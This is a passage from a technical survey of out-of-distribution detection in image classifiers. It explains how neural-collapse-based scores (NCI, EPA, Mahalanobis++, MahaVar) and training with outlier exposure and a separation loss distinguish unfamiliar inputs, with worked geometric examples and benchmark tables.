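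## Scoring an input by its angle, length and distances to the classes

The share of a feature that lies inside the class subspace does not depend on the feature's position within that subspace, so it misses outliers such as $(0.5, 0.866, 0)$ in the three-class example. Liu and Qin's detector, NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired), compares a feature with the weight vector of only the predicted class. Related detectors instead measure distances to the class means, or combine the angle to the class subspace with other information.

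### Why training features line up with weight vectors

NCI rests on a theorem that combines NC1 and NC3. If training features converge on their class means and the weight vectors align with those means, a centred training feature must become a multiple of its own class weight vector:

$$h_{i,c} - \mu_G \to \lambda_c w_c, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|_2}{\|w_c\|_2}.$$

The proof has two steps. The trace of $\Sigma_W$ is the average squared distance between a training feature and its class mean. An average of squares over a fixed training set can vanish only if every term does, so NC1 implies $h_{i,c} - \mu_c \to 0$ for each example separately. The triangle inequality then gives

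$$\left\| \frac{h_{i,c} - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|_2} - \frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|_2} \right\|_2 \leq \frac{\|h_{i,c} - \mu_c\|_2}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|_2} + \left\| \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|_2} - \frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|_2} \right\|_2.$$

The first term on the right vanishes by the previous step, as long as the class means do not shrink towards the global mean. The second vanishes by NC3.

The theorem does not use NC2, so the class means need not form a simplex ETF. It does need NC3, and Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW fails to produce it. The theorem also covers only training features. Liu and Qin hypothesize that new ID inputs follow the same trend and OOD inputs do not, even in networks far from full collapse. In their CIFAR-10 network at epoch 50, NCI already had an AUROC of 94.44% against house numbers, compared with 91.27% for the maximum softmax probability.

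### Computing the NCI score

For an input with predicted class $c$, Liu and Qin define the angle score

$$\mathrm{pScore} = \cos(w_c,\, h - \mu_G)\,\|w_c\|_2.$$

A threshold on this score accepts a cone of directions around each weight vector. The factor $\|w_c\|_2$ widens the cone for classes with longer weight vectors, and these classes tend to have larger decision regions.

Liu and Qin compared this score with two alternatives on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Averaged over five OOD datasets, AUROC was 84.41% for the angle score, 83.31% for the plain cosine and 75.24% for the straight-line distance between $h - \mu_G$ and $\lambda_c w_c$. They attribute the distance's lower AUROC to $\lambda_c$, which the angle score doesn't need and which is hard to estimate before a network has converged.

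NCI then adds a term for the length of the feature:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{pScore} + \alpha \|h\|_1.$$

The L1 norm $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. In the three-class example, the angle is enough to detect $(0.5, 0.866, 0)$, because its cosine with each of its two nearest weight vectors is only 0.5. A feature at $(0.1, 0, 0)$ has a cosine of 1, the same as a training feature, so only its length distinguishes it.

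The length term can also make the ranking worse. The long outlier feature $(8, 13.86, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.5 and an L1 norm of 21.86, while a training feature at $(8, 0, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 and an L1 norm of 8. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the outlier scores 0.72 and the training feature 1.08, so the ranking is right. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they score 2.69 and 1.80, so the outlier is wrongly ranked as more familiar than the training feature.

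To choose $\alpha$, Liu and Qin generate images in which every pixel is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. They use these images as the OOD inputs in a validation set, on which they compare four strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$. This is fairer than tuning on the test outliers, as Ben Ammar and colleagues did for NECO, but pure noise is an extreme kind of far-OOD input, so the best strength for it may not be the best for near-OOD images. Liu and Qin chose $10^{-3}$ for the ImageNet networks. Varying it by 40% in either direction on ResNet-50 changed average AUROC by less than half a point.

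NCI also needs little memory and computation. It stores the global mean in addition to the classifier's weights, and its computation per input grows in proportion to the feature dimension. On a Tesla T4 graphics card, classifying and scoring an ImageNet image took 6.84 milliseconds with NCI, 6.85 with the maximum softmax probability and 9.55 with NECO. For a CIFAR-10 image, NCI took 0.54 milliseconds, compared with 1.95 for a nearest-neighbour search through training features.

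### The choice of origin

The theorem holds only after subtracting the global mean. Suppose every feature in the three-class network shifts by $(0, 0, 10)$, so that class 1 training features lie at $(8, 0, 10)$. Their cosine with $w_1$ is 0.62 when measured from the origin, while an outlier at $(8, 0, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 and looks more typical than any training example. After subtracting the global mean, the class 1 training features have a cosine of 1 and the outlier has a cosine of 0.62. ReLU networks always have some such shift.

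The length term uses the uncentred feature, and neural collapse does not justify this choice. In the earlier non-negative example, the class means are $(6, 0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 6, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 6, 0)$, and the global mean is $(2, 2, 2, 0)$. An outlier at $(2.1, 1.95, 1.95, 0)$ is almost at the global mean. Its centred part is small but points along $w_1$, and its entries add up to 6, like those of a class 1 training feature. NCI therefore gives the two the same score, although their Euclidean lengths, 3.47 and 6, clearly differ.

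The L1 norm did better than Euclidean length in practice. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, it gave a higher AUROC on all five OOD datasets, including 96.95% against 93.96% on iNaturalist. NC2 concerns Euclidean lengths, so something other than collapse must explain the difference.

### Why unfamiliar inputs often have short features

Liu and Qin use the simplex ETF to explain why OOD features are short. Its vectors are as far apart as possible, so training features must be long enough to spread out. OOD inputs are not used in training, so nothing pushes their features outwards.

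The first half of this argument has a gap, because a simplex ETF fixes the angles between vectors and makes their lengths equal, but does not make them large. If every vector were a hundred times shorter, they would still form a simplex ETF. Training lengthens features because a longer feature in the right direction produces larger logits and a lower cross-entropy loss, until weight decay balances the gain. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this version of the argument. It also warns that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network) can activate a network's filters. A network applies the same filters to every image, so an unfamiliar image with familiar parts can get a long feature even if the network never trained on it.

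A rival explanation is that OOD features are short because the network recognises little in the input. Apart from the bias, the logit of class $c$ is $\|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos(w_c, h)$, so a long feature that points towards one class produces a confident prediction. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) attributes to Park and colleagues the view that feature length is equivalent to a confidence score.

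The two explanations overlap, because the same loss lengthens features and raises confidence, but they differ on near-OOD inputs. An unfamiliar image that resembles a trained class should have a short feature if absence from training is enough to make features short, but a long one if length reflects recognition. Liu and Qin's own measurements fit the second explanation better. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the L1 norm alone had an AUROC of 90.86% on iNaturalist and 88.16% on textures, but only about 68% on each of the near-OOD datasets SSB-hard and NINCO.

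A comparison between datasets also counts against collapse as the explanation. Features cluster more tightly in CIFAR-10 networks than in ImageNet networks, so if collapse made length useful, length should help more on CIFAR-10. But adding the length term raised NCI's average AUROC by about four points on ImageNet and left it unchanged on CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon (2026) reran NCI in *MahaVar* with real outliers for validation, and the best strength for the length term was zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

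Müller and Hein dispute that OOD features are generally shorter. They note that the evidence from Park and colleagues came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Such training also favours collapse, so collapse may still be linked to short OOD features in those networks. For an arbitrary pretrained model, the length gap is worth measuring before relying on it.

### NCI against other post-hoc detectors

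Liu and Qin compared NCI with thirteen detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives average AUROC for some of them. The nearest-neighbour detector scales all features to unit length and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training feature. Scale multiplies each feature by a factor calculated from its largest entries and then computes the energy score.

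| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Mean of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.83 | 81.55 | 85.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.18 | 82.55 | 87.4 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 84.44 | 88.2 |
| NECO | 90.03 | 85.93 | 88.0 |
| Scale | 86.01 | 90.28 | 88.1 |
| NCI without the length term | 90.47 | 84.41 | 87.4 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 88.56 | 89.5 |

NCI has the best mean but is not the best detector on either benchmark. Nearest neighbours is best on CIFAR-10 and Scale is best on ImageNet, but each does much worse on the other dataset. Someone who has to choose one detector without knowing the network might reasonably prefer NCI. There is less reason to choose it for a particular CIFAR-10 network, because its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 36.27%, barely better than the 37.20% of the maximum softmax probability and well behind the 27.38% of nearest neighbours.

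The length term accounts for NCI's lead. Without it, NCI's mean is no better than that of nearest neighbours. Length also helps other detectors that rely on clusters. On ImageNet, adding the L1 norm to the nearest-neighbour score raised its AUROC from 82.43% to 86.37%, although Liu and Qin set the norm's strength to the value that performed best in that experiment.

Results on other networks were mixed. On a DenseNet, NCI had the highest average AUROC for both CIFAR-10 (94.49%) and CIFAR-100 (83.26%). On an ImageNet ViT, it scored 93.64%, slightly below Scale's 94.09%. On Swin v2, it scored 80.97%, compared with 76.71% for Scale, the best of the four other methods tested.

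### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can also ask how far a feature lies from the nearest class mean. Plain Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, but a displacement of 5 means more along an axis where training features hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this with the inverse of the within-class covariance:

$$d_c(x) = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} (h - \mu_c), \qquad s(x) = -\min_c d_c(x).$$

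This amounts to modelling each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. If the within-class variance along the unused axis were 0.1, that axis would contribute $25/0.1 = 250$ to the squared distance for the feature $(4, 0, 5)$. The score therefore reflects both distance from the class subspace and distance from the class mean within it. It also requires incomplete collapse, because $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse once NC1 holds exactly.

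The detector works much better with some networks than with others. On the near-OOD dataset NINCO, Müller and Hein found an FPR95 of 31.3% with one ViT and 58.2% with a SwinV2 network that classified ImageNet more accurately. They traced the SwinV2 network's worse result to the lengths of its features, which varied far more between and within classes than the Gaussian model allows, so a single covariance fitted many classes badly. Long features received OOD-like scores and short ones ID-like scores, whether the input was ID or OOD. When Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD features, detection improved, and when they shortened them, it got worse.

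Short OOD features therefore help NCI detect outliers but can cause the Mahalanobis distance to miss them. Many of SwinV2's OOD features were fairly short, and the Mahalanobis detector accepted them as in-distribution. Images of a single colour often produce very short features, which explains why this detector sometimes fails on inputs that look easy to reject.

Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature, including test features, by its Euclidean length before estimating the means and covariance or computing scores. For SwinV2, this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM and 46.0% for NECO. Mahalanobis++ was the best of sixteen methods on 30 of the 44 models. Normalisation made results worse on three models, two of which were ViTs whose feature lengths already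 fitted the Gaussian model.

### EPA: an angle combined with entropy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, also use the angle between a feature and the class subspace. They argue that under collapse, training features lie in this subspace at a constant distance from its centre. The same scatter outside the subspace tilts a long feature less than a short one, so ID features should make small angles with the subspace. Collapse should also concentrate the softmax probabilities of ID inputs on a single class. The angle doesn't measure this, so they add the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

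With $o'$ as the origin and the columns of $R$ as an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the score is

$$\theta(x) = \arccos \frac{\|R^\top (h - o')\|_2}{\|h - o'\|_2}, \qquad H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x) = \beta\,\theta(x) + H(x), \qquad \beta = \frac{\max_i H(x_i)}{\min_i \theta(x_i)},$$

where the maximum and minimum run over a sample of training images. A higher score means that the input is more likely to be OOD. Since $\beta$ comes from training data, it needs no outliers, but it depends on two extreme examples, and it would grow without limit as collapse became complete and the smallest angle approached zero.

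As in ViM, measuring features from the origin $o' = -W^{\dagger} b$ removes the biases. Zhang and colleagues argue that under collapse the step from $o'$ to the global mean is orthogonal to the class subspace, so starting from $o'$ makes ID features longer and their angles smaller. An orthogonal step alone would increase the angles, because it would move the training feature $(8, 0, 0)$ to, say, $(8, 0, 10)$, well outside the plane of the weight vectors. The method still works because EPA computes its basis without subtracting the global mean, so the step becomes one of the basis directions. Under full collapse the basis would need $C - 1$ directions for the classes and one for the step, or $C$ in total, which matches the 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues used for two of their ImageNet networks.

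The evaluation of EPA used three ImageNet networks and four OOD datasets. Average AUROC was 90.87% for the angle alone, 82.48% for the entropy alone and 92.71% for the two together. Using the global mean as the origin instead of $o'$ lowered the combined figure to 90.35%. EPA had the best average among nine detectors on every network. On a Swin Transformer it reached 96.22%, with ViM second at 94.11%. The nearest-neighbour detector beat EPA on ImageNet-O with both convolutional networks. The comparison did not include NECO or NCI.

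### MahaVar: how the distances vary across classes

The Mahalanobis score keeps only the smallest of an input's $C$ distances. Kim and Yoon sorted all of them and found a regular difference. For ID inputs, the distance to the nearest class is far below the rest, which level off at similar values. For OOD inputs the smallest distance stands out less. MahaVar adds the variance of the distances across classes to the Mahalanobis++ score:

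$$s(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c[d_c(x)].$$

Their theory uses squared Euclidean distances between a centred feature $\hat{h}$ of unit length and class means of length $R$ that form a simplex ETF around zero. Each distance is then $1 + R^2 - 2\,\hat{h} \cdot \mu_c$, and only the last term varies between classes. The inner products add up to zero because the means do, and the symmetry of the ETF fixes the sum of their squares. The result is

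$$\mathrm{Var}_c\,\|\hat{h} - \mu_c\|_2^2 = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\rho(x),$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the squared length of the part of $\hat{h}$ inside the class subspace. This is the square of the ratio that NuSA uses. In an ideally collapsed network, the variance across classes adds to the distance exactly the information that the subspace detectors already used.

The identity also shows that the variance does not measure how sharply one class stands out. With $R = 1$, a class 1 training feature in the three-class example has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3. The feature $(0.5, 0.866, 0)$, which lies between two classes, has squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Both sets have a variance of 2. Skewness, which measures asymmetry, would distinguish them. Kim and Yoon added it and gained only 0.08 points of AUROC, and the best sign for the new term differed between networks.

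Kim and Yoon's theorem guarantees that an ID input has a higher variance than an OOD input whose inner product with every class mean is small enough. This condition is hard to meet. With 1,000 classes and perfect collapse, each inner product would have to be below about 0.03 in absolute value, but for a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, the largest of the 1,000 cosines is typically around 0.07. Kim and Yoon also show that whenever the condition holds, the nearest distance already ranks the pair correctly.

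The variance matters more when an outlier lies closer to some class mean than an ID input does, but has a larger component outside the class subspace. A large enough $\alpha$ then ranks the two inputs correctly. This works only if $\rho$ is higher for the ID input than for the outlier. Kim and Yoon found that this was true on average in all 22 combinations of network and dataset they checked that had at least as many feature dimensions as classes.

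On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, MahaVar raised AUROC from 87.75% for Mahalanobis++ to 88.64% and lowered FPR95 from 47.42% to 44.74%. The variance term alone reached an AUROC of 59.91%. AUROC rose by about 1.2 points on each of the two networks with more feature dimensions than classes, and by 0.3 on a ViT with fewer. This is consistent with the theory, but three networks are a small sample. On a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, however, the variance term raised FPR95 from 60.15% to 83.94%.

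Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation outliers from the same collections as some of the test outliers, and they acknowledge that such data are rarely available in deployment. They also tried dividing the variance by the nearest distance, which removes $\alpha$. On ResNet-50 this did slightly better than the tuned version, with an AUROC of 88.40% against 88.24%.

### What each score can and cannot detect

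The scores differ in the three-class example. The table assumes a training feature at $(8, 0, 0)$ and a within-class variance of 1 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the squared Euclidean distance. The variance in the last column uses features and class means scaled to unit length.

| Feature | Cosine with predicted class | L1 norm | Angle to class subspace | Entropy | Nearest squared distance | Variance across classes |
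| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 8 | 0° | 0.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0° | 1.10 | 62 | 2.00 |
| (4, 0, 5) | 0.62 | 9 | 51° | 0.03 | 41 | 0.78 |
| (0.5, 0.866, 0) | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0° | 0.95 | 57 | 2.00 |
| (8, 13.86, 0) | 0.50 | 21.9 | 0° | 0.69 | 192 | 2.00 |
| (16, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 16 | 0° | 0.00 | 64 | 2.00 |

NCI's angle detects a feature that leaves the class subspace and a feature that lies between two classes, but NCI needs its length term to detect $(0.1, 0, 0)$. EPA's angle detects only $(4, 0, 5)$. EPA's entropy detects three of the outliers that its angle misses, including the long one between two classes, which NECO accepts.

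The nearest distance flags every outlier in the table, and it alone flags $(16, 0, 0)$, which NCI rates as more familiar than the training feature. This advantage depends on training features having a consistent length. In a network like SwinV2, where lengths vary widely, an ordinary input may lie at $(16, 0, 0)$. Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar avoid that false alarm by discarding length, but as a result they cannot distinguish $(0.1, 0, 0)$ or $(16, 0, 0)$ from the training feature.

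Kim and Yoon ran many of these detectors on the same three ImageNet networks. The table gives average AUROC over five OOD datasets.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 90.42 | 63.57 | 68.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.46 | 85.83 | 83.79 |
| ViM | 84.31 | 87.07 | 86.41 |
| NCI | 88.17 | 84.44 | 82.91 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.54 | 87.08 | 87.10 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.05 | 88.29 | 87.90 |
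| MahaVar | 88.24 | 89.49 | 88.20 |

NCI and MahaVar perform almost equally well on ResNet-50, but on the two transformers NCI does worse than even the plain Mahalanobis distance. Scale drops from first place on ResNet-50 to last on the transformers. Normalised distances are the most consistent choice here, which agrees with Müller and Hein's results on 44 models. Much of their benefit comes from normalisation and the covariance, neither of which depends on the simplex ETF.

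Which origin to use is still unsettled. Kim and Yoon's theory requires subtracting the global mean before normalising, as NCI does for its angle. When they did this on ResNet-50, the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ fell from 87.05% to 78.70%, but it hardly changed on the transformers. They link the fall to ReLU features, noting that the global mean had a length of 21.5 in ResNet-50 and about 2 in the other networks, but they leave a full explanation to future work.

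All of these detectors often accept near-OOD inputs as in-distribution. On SSB-hard, MahaVar wrongly accepted 70% to 84% of the OOD images, depending on the network, and Scale accepted 78% even on ResNet-50, where it performed best. If an unfamiliar image produces a feature at $(8, 0, 0)$, no score computed from that feature can separate the image from the training data.

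## How the separation loss moves outlier features into unused dimensions

A post-hoc detector must use a trained network's features as they are, but further training can change them. The separation loss does this by penalising outlier features that point along the class weight vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed it in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* as an addition to the older outlier exposure method.

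### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on a second dataset of auxiliary outliers, which doesn't overlap with the OOD data used for testing. The classifier keeps learning its ordinary task, and it also learns to give every class the same probability on the auxiliary outliers. The loss for an outlier $x$ is

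$$L_{\text{OE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \log p_c(x).$$

The loss on an outlier is smallest, at $\log C$, when every $p_c$ equals $1/C$. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy on ID data plus $\lambda$ times the average outlier loss. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for a $\lambda$ that hardly affects classification accuracy and set it to $0.5$.

In most of their image experiments, they took a trained classifier and fine-tuned it this way for ten epochs. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, with the images that also appear in CIFAR removed. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The training outliers needn't look like the ones the detector has to find later. For example, a house-number classifier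 trained with natural photographs as outliers could then detect emojis. But images distorted with noise were useless as training outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

Some outliers are much more useful than others. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) sorted 29,850 auxiliary images by the cosine between their features and the nearest class mean of a CIFAR-10 network. Training with only the 13,035 most similar images gave a near-OOD AUROC of 94.45%, slightly above the 94.14% from training with all of them. A group of 1,289 less similar images gave 88.82%, barely better than the 88.03% without any outliers. That group was also about a tenth the size, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of quantity. Abrahao concludes that outlier exposure works by adjusting the classifier near the boundary of the known classes, and that covering the full range of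 possible outliers matters little.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on images of known classes whose appearance has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without, and found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on such images by more than 10%.

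### Where outlier exposure leaves new outliers

Outlier exposure acts on the outputs and constrains the features only indirectly. To see how it affects them, Wu and colleagues plotted the features of test images from two CIFAR-10 classes together with those of house-number images, which were absent from training. Two axes of the plot followed the weight vectors of the two classes, and the third followed the main direction of the OOD features. After outlier exposure, the house-number features formed a tighter group, further from the two classes. But they still lay almost entirely in the same subspace as the ID features, with only a small component along the third axis. This observation motivated the separation loss.

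A table in the published version of the paper makes the observation look less clear-cut. It gives the reconstruction error of unseen OOD features, which measures how much of a feature lies outside the span of the weight vectors. The error averaged 0.32 in an ordinary network, 0.83 after outlier exposure and 0.86 after the full new method. By this measure, outlier exposure had already moved the outliers most of the way out of the span. Feature length might explain why the plot and the table seem to disagree, because a very short feature looks flat in a plot even when it points mostly along the third axis.

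The networks differ more clearly in the angle between an OOD feature and the weight vector of its predicted class. In the same table, the average cosine of this angle was 0.47 in the ordinary network, 0.32 after outlier exposure and practically zero after the new method.

### Describing the classes instead of the outliers

Outliers come from many unrelated categories, so their features scatter and their mean describes none of them well. Pushing the averages of two groups apart, as some training methods do to separate classes, therefore suits outliers less well than groups that cluster around their mean. Losses that compare whole distributions have a similar difficulty, because they need a description of the outlier distribution. Maximising the distance between outliers and the weight vectors has no finite solution, since features can always grow longer.

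Neural collapse makes it possible to avoid the problem, because the ID features lie near the class weight vectors, in a low-dimensional subspace. A loss can therefore penalise outliers for being in that subspace and leave them free to scatter anywhere else.

In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) later tested whether modelling the outliers as well would help. They learned one low-dimensional subspace for ID features and another for auxiliary outliers, then scored each input by comparing how well the two subspaces reconstructed its feature. On ImageNet, average FPR95 was 36.32% with both subspaces, 38.18% with only the ID subspace and 76.61% with only the outlier subspace. Modelling the outliers helped a little, but most of the benefit came from modelling the ID features, which supports Wu and colleagues' choice.

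### The separation loss

Let $z = h/\|h\|_2$ be an outlier's feature scaled to unit length, and let $\hat{w}_c = w_c/\|w_c\|_2$ be the scaled weight vector of class $c$. The separation loss is the average absolute cosine between them:

$$L_{\text{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} |z \cdot \hat{w}_c|.$$

The separation loss is zero exactly when the feature is orthogonal to every weight vector. In the three-class example, the outlier $(0.5, 0.866, 0)$ has cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so its loss is $2/3$, or about 0.667. A perfect class 1 feature at $(8, 0, 0)$ has cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which give the same loss. Turning the outlier within the plane of the weight vectors can reduce its loss only to 0.577. Moving it to $(0.05, 0.087, 1)$, mostly along the unused axis, reduces the loss to about 0.07.

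Only the part of the feature inside the class subspace affects the dot products, so the loss factors neatly:

$$L_{\text{Sep}}(h) = \frac{\|h^{\parallel}\|_2}{\|h\|_2} \, L_{\text{Sep}}(h^{\parallel}).$$

The first factor is the ratio that NuSA uses to detect outliers. The separation loss therefore trains the network to lower this ratio on auxiliary outliers, and subspace detectors measure it after training.

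The separation loss is also stricter than NC5. The earlier outliers $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(-5, 0, 1)$ satisfy NC5 because their first coordinates cancel in the average. The separation loss takes absolute values for each outlier separately, so both have a loss of 0.65.

Under the factored form, if a feature lies exactly in the class subspace, a tiny step out of it leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the gradient doesn't push the feature outwards. Once a feature has some component outside the subspace, the gradient pushes that component to grow. Real outliers have such a component from the start. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Abrahao found that 65% of the squared length of OOD features lay in the class subspace and 35% outside it.

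### Two losses with the same optimum

Wu and colleagues present feature separation as a different goal from output separation, but under ideal collapse the two losses have the same optimum. Suppose the weight vectors sum to zero and the biases are equal, both of which hold at the optimum that Zhu and colleagues derived. If the network gives an outlier exactly uniform probabilities, all its logits are equal, so $w_c \cdot h$ has the same value $a$ for every class. Adding up over the classes gives

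$$C a = \Big(\sum_c w_c\Big) \cdot h = 0,$$

so $a = 0$ and the feature is orthogonal to every weight vector. Conversely, an orthogonal feature has equal logits and uniform probabilities. The only exception is the zero feature, which minimises outlier exposure but has no direction, so its separation loss is undefined.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) had already noticed these two kinds of solution in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, which studied the same uniform-output loss. They proved that, without biases, a zero feature minimises the loss. They noted that features orthogonal to all the weight vectors might also minimise it, but considered this solution unstable because a small perturbation could quickly make the outputs less uniform. They therefore added a penalty that shrinks outlier features towards zero and keeps ID features above a minimum length. Wu and colleagues instead steer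 outliers towards the orthogonal solution.

The two losses behave differently near the optimum. For a simplex ETF of unit weight vectors with equal biases, and small logit differences, outlier exposure is approximately

$$L_{\text{OE}} \approx \log C + \frac{\|h^{\parallel}\|_2^2}{2(C-1)}.$$

The second term depends on the length of the feature's component inside the class subspace, and not on anything outside it. A network can therefore nearly minimize the outlier exposure loss by shrinking the feature without changing its direction. The separation loss depends only on direction, so shrinking the feature doesn't change it.

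| Outlier feature | Logits | Outlier exposure loss | Separation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.866, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1.299 | 0.667 |
| (0.05, 0.087, 0) | 0.05, 0.05, −0.1 | 1.101 | 0.667 |
| (0.05, 0.087, 1) | 0.05, 0.05, −0.1 | 1.101 | 0.07 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1.099 | 0 |

Shrinking the first feature to a tenth of its length brings the outlier exposure loss within 0.003 of its minimum, $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, but leaves the separation loss at 0.667. Adding a component along the unused axis then lowers the separation loss to 0.07 without changing the logits.

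Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra component may help a detector that uses only logits because, when new outliers differ from the auxiliary ones, their features will vary mostly along the new dimensions, where variation doesn't affect the outputs. Dhamija and colleagues' concern about perturbations is a reason to expect the opposite. When a long feature tilts slightly towards the class subspace, its logits change more than a short feature's would under the same tilt. Which effect is larger depends on how unseen outliers vary, and the geometry of the ID classes doesn't determine that.

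### When the optima differ

The shared optimum depends on the weight vectors summing to zero, and Zhao and colleagues found that they do not under the optimiser AdamW. Suppose every weight vector in the three-class example has an extra component of 1 along the third axis. A feature at $(0, 0, 5)$ then has a logit of 5 for every class, so its probabilities are uniform and the outlier exposure loss is at its minimum. Its cosine with every weight vector is 0.71, however, so the separation loss would still push it away from them, which outlier exposure would not do.

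Biases can put the losses in conflict. ReLU features have a non-zero global mean, and Zhu and colleagues explain that the biases can compensate for it. If the global mean is $(10, 0, 0)$, biases of −10, 5 and 5 cancel its effect on the logits. The network then assigns uniform probabilities to a feature at the global mean, but the feature's separation loss is 0.667. A feature at $(0, 0, 1)$ has zero separation loss, but the network divides almost all its probability between classes 2 and 3. The conflict arises because the separation loss measures angles from the origin and ignores the biases. The conflict disappears when the global mean is orthogonal to the weight vectors.

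In that case, outliers may not need new dimensions. In the earlier non-negative example, with weight vectors along the centred class means, an outlier at the global mean, $(2, 2, 2, 0)$, has zero separation loss. Its fourth entry, the only one that no class uses, is also zero. A ReLU network can therefore reach zero separation loss by removing from an outlier's features whatever distinguishes the classes and keeping what the classes have in common.

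Another objection concerns the optimum that both losses share. An unfamiliar truck resembles a pickup truck more than a flower, but both losses penalise the network for representing that resemblance. *BootOOD* argues that orthogonality is too strict for near-OOD inputs, whose features may naturally lie between the directions of known classes. *AOE* (2026) argues that uniform labels for outliers cause a related problem in the outputs, by shrinking the differences between the network's predictions for the ID classes. It instead labels each outlier with a softened version of the network's own prediction, which preserves some of the resemblance.

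### The cluster loss and the full objective

The separation loss works best if ID features stay out of the directions that outliers are moving into. Wu and colleagues therefore add a cluster loss, which aligns each ID feature with the weight vector of its own class $y$:

$$L_{\text{Clu}} = -z_{\text{ID}} \cdot \hat{w}_y,$$

where $z_{\text{ID}}$ is the ID feature scaled to unit length. The minimum is −1, when the two point in the same direction. A class 1 feature at $(8, 0, 3)$ has a cluster loss of −0.94, and removing its component along the unused axis lowers the loss to −1. The cluster loss thus strengthens the alignment that neural collapse already produces, although it has no direct effect on length.

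The full objective combines four losses, two on ID data and two on auxiliary outliers:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{Clu}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\lambda L_{\text{OE}} + \beta L_{\text{Sep}}\big].$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Wu and colleagues keep $\lambda = 0.5$ from earlier work and set $\alpha = \beta = 1$ for simplicity. Outlier exposure is still useful in this objective because it accounts for the biases and directly controls the softmax probabilities, which the final detector uses.

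The two feature losses can be used with a different output loss. Wu and colleagues also combined them with an energy-based loss, which penalises ID inputs whose energy is above one threshold and outliers whose energy is below another.

### Two stages of training

The separation loss needs weight vectors that already indicate where the ID features are, so training has two stages. The network first trains with cross-entropy until collapse begins to appear, then with all four losses. Someone who starts from a well-trained classifier can skip the first stage.

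For CIFAR, Wu and colleagues started from a Wide ResNet saved at epoch 99 of a 200-epoch run. They trained it for another 50 epochs and added the separation and cluster losses after the 25th. Each step used 128 ID images and 256 outliers, drawn from a random selection of 300,000 Tiny Images. For ImageNet, they started from a standard pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for five epochs with both losses from the start. The outliers there came from ImageNet-21K, which covers many more categories.

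The first stage mattered less than the motivation suggests. Wu and colleagues varied the number of cross-entropy epochs on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 50, and average FPR95 stayed between 2.01% and 2.56%. Skipping the stage gave an FPR95 of 2.53% and lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point. But the starting network was already half-trained, and the cluster loss itself encourages alignment, so this doesn't show that the method would work without collapse.

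### The score at test time

After training, Wu and colleagues score an input by adding the average absolute cosine to the maximum softmax probability:

$$S(x) = \max_c p_c + \frac{1}{C} \sum_c |z \cdot \hat{w}_c|.$$

A higher score means the input is more likely to be ID. The second term is the separation loss applied to the test input, and it adds information that the logits lack. In the three-class example, $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(4, 0, 5)$ both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.995, but their cosine terms are 0.667 and 0.416, so their full scores are 1.66 and 1.41.

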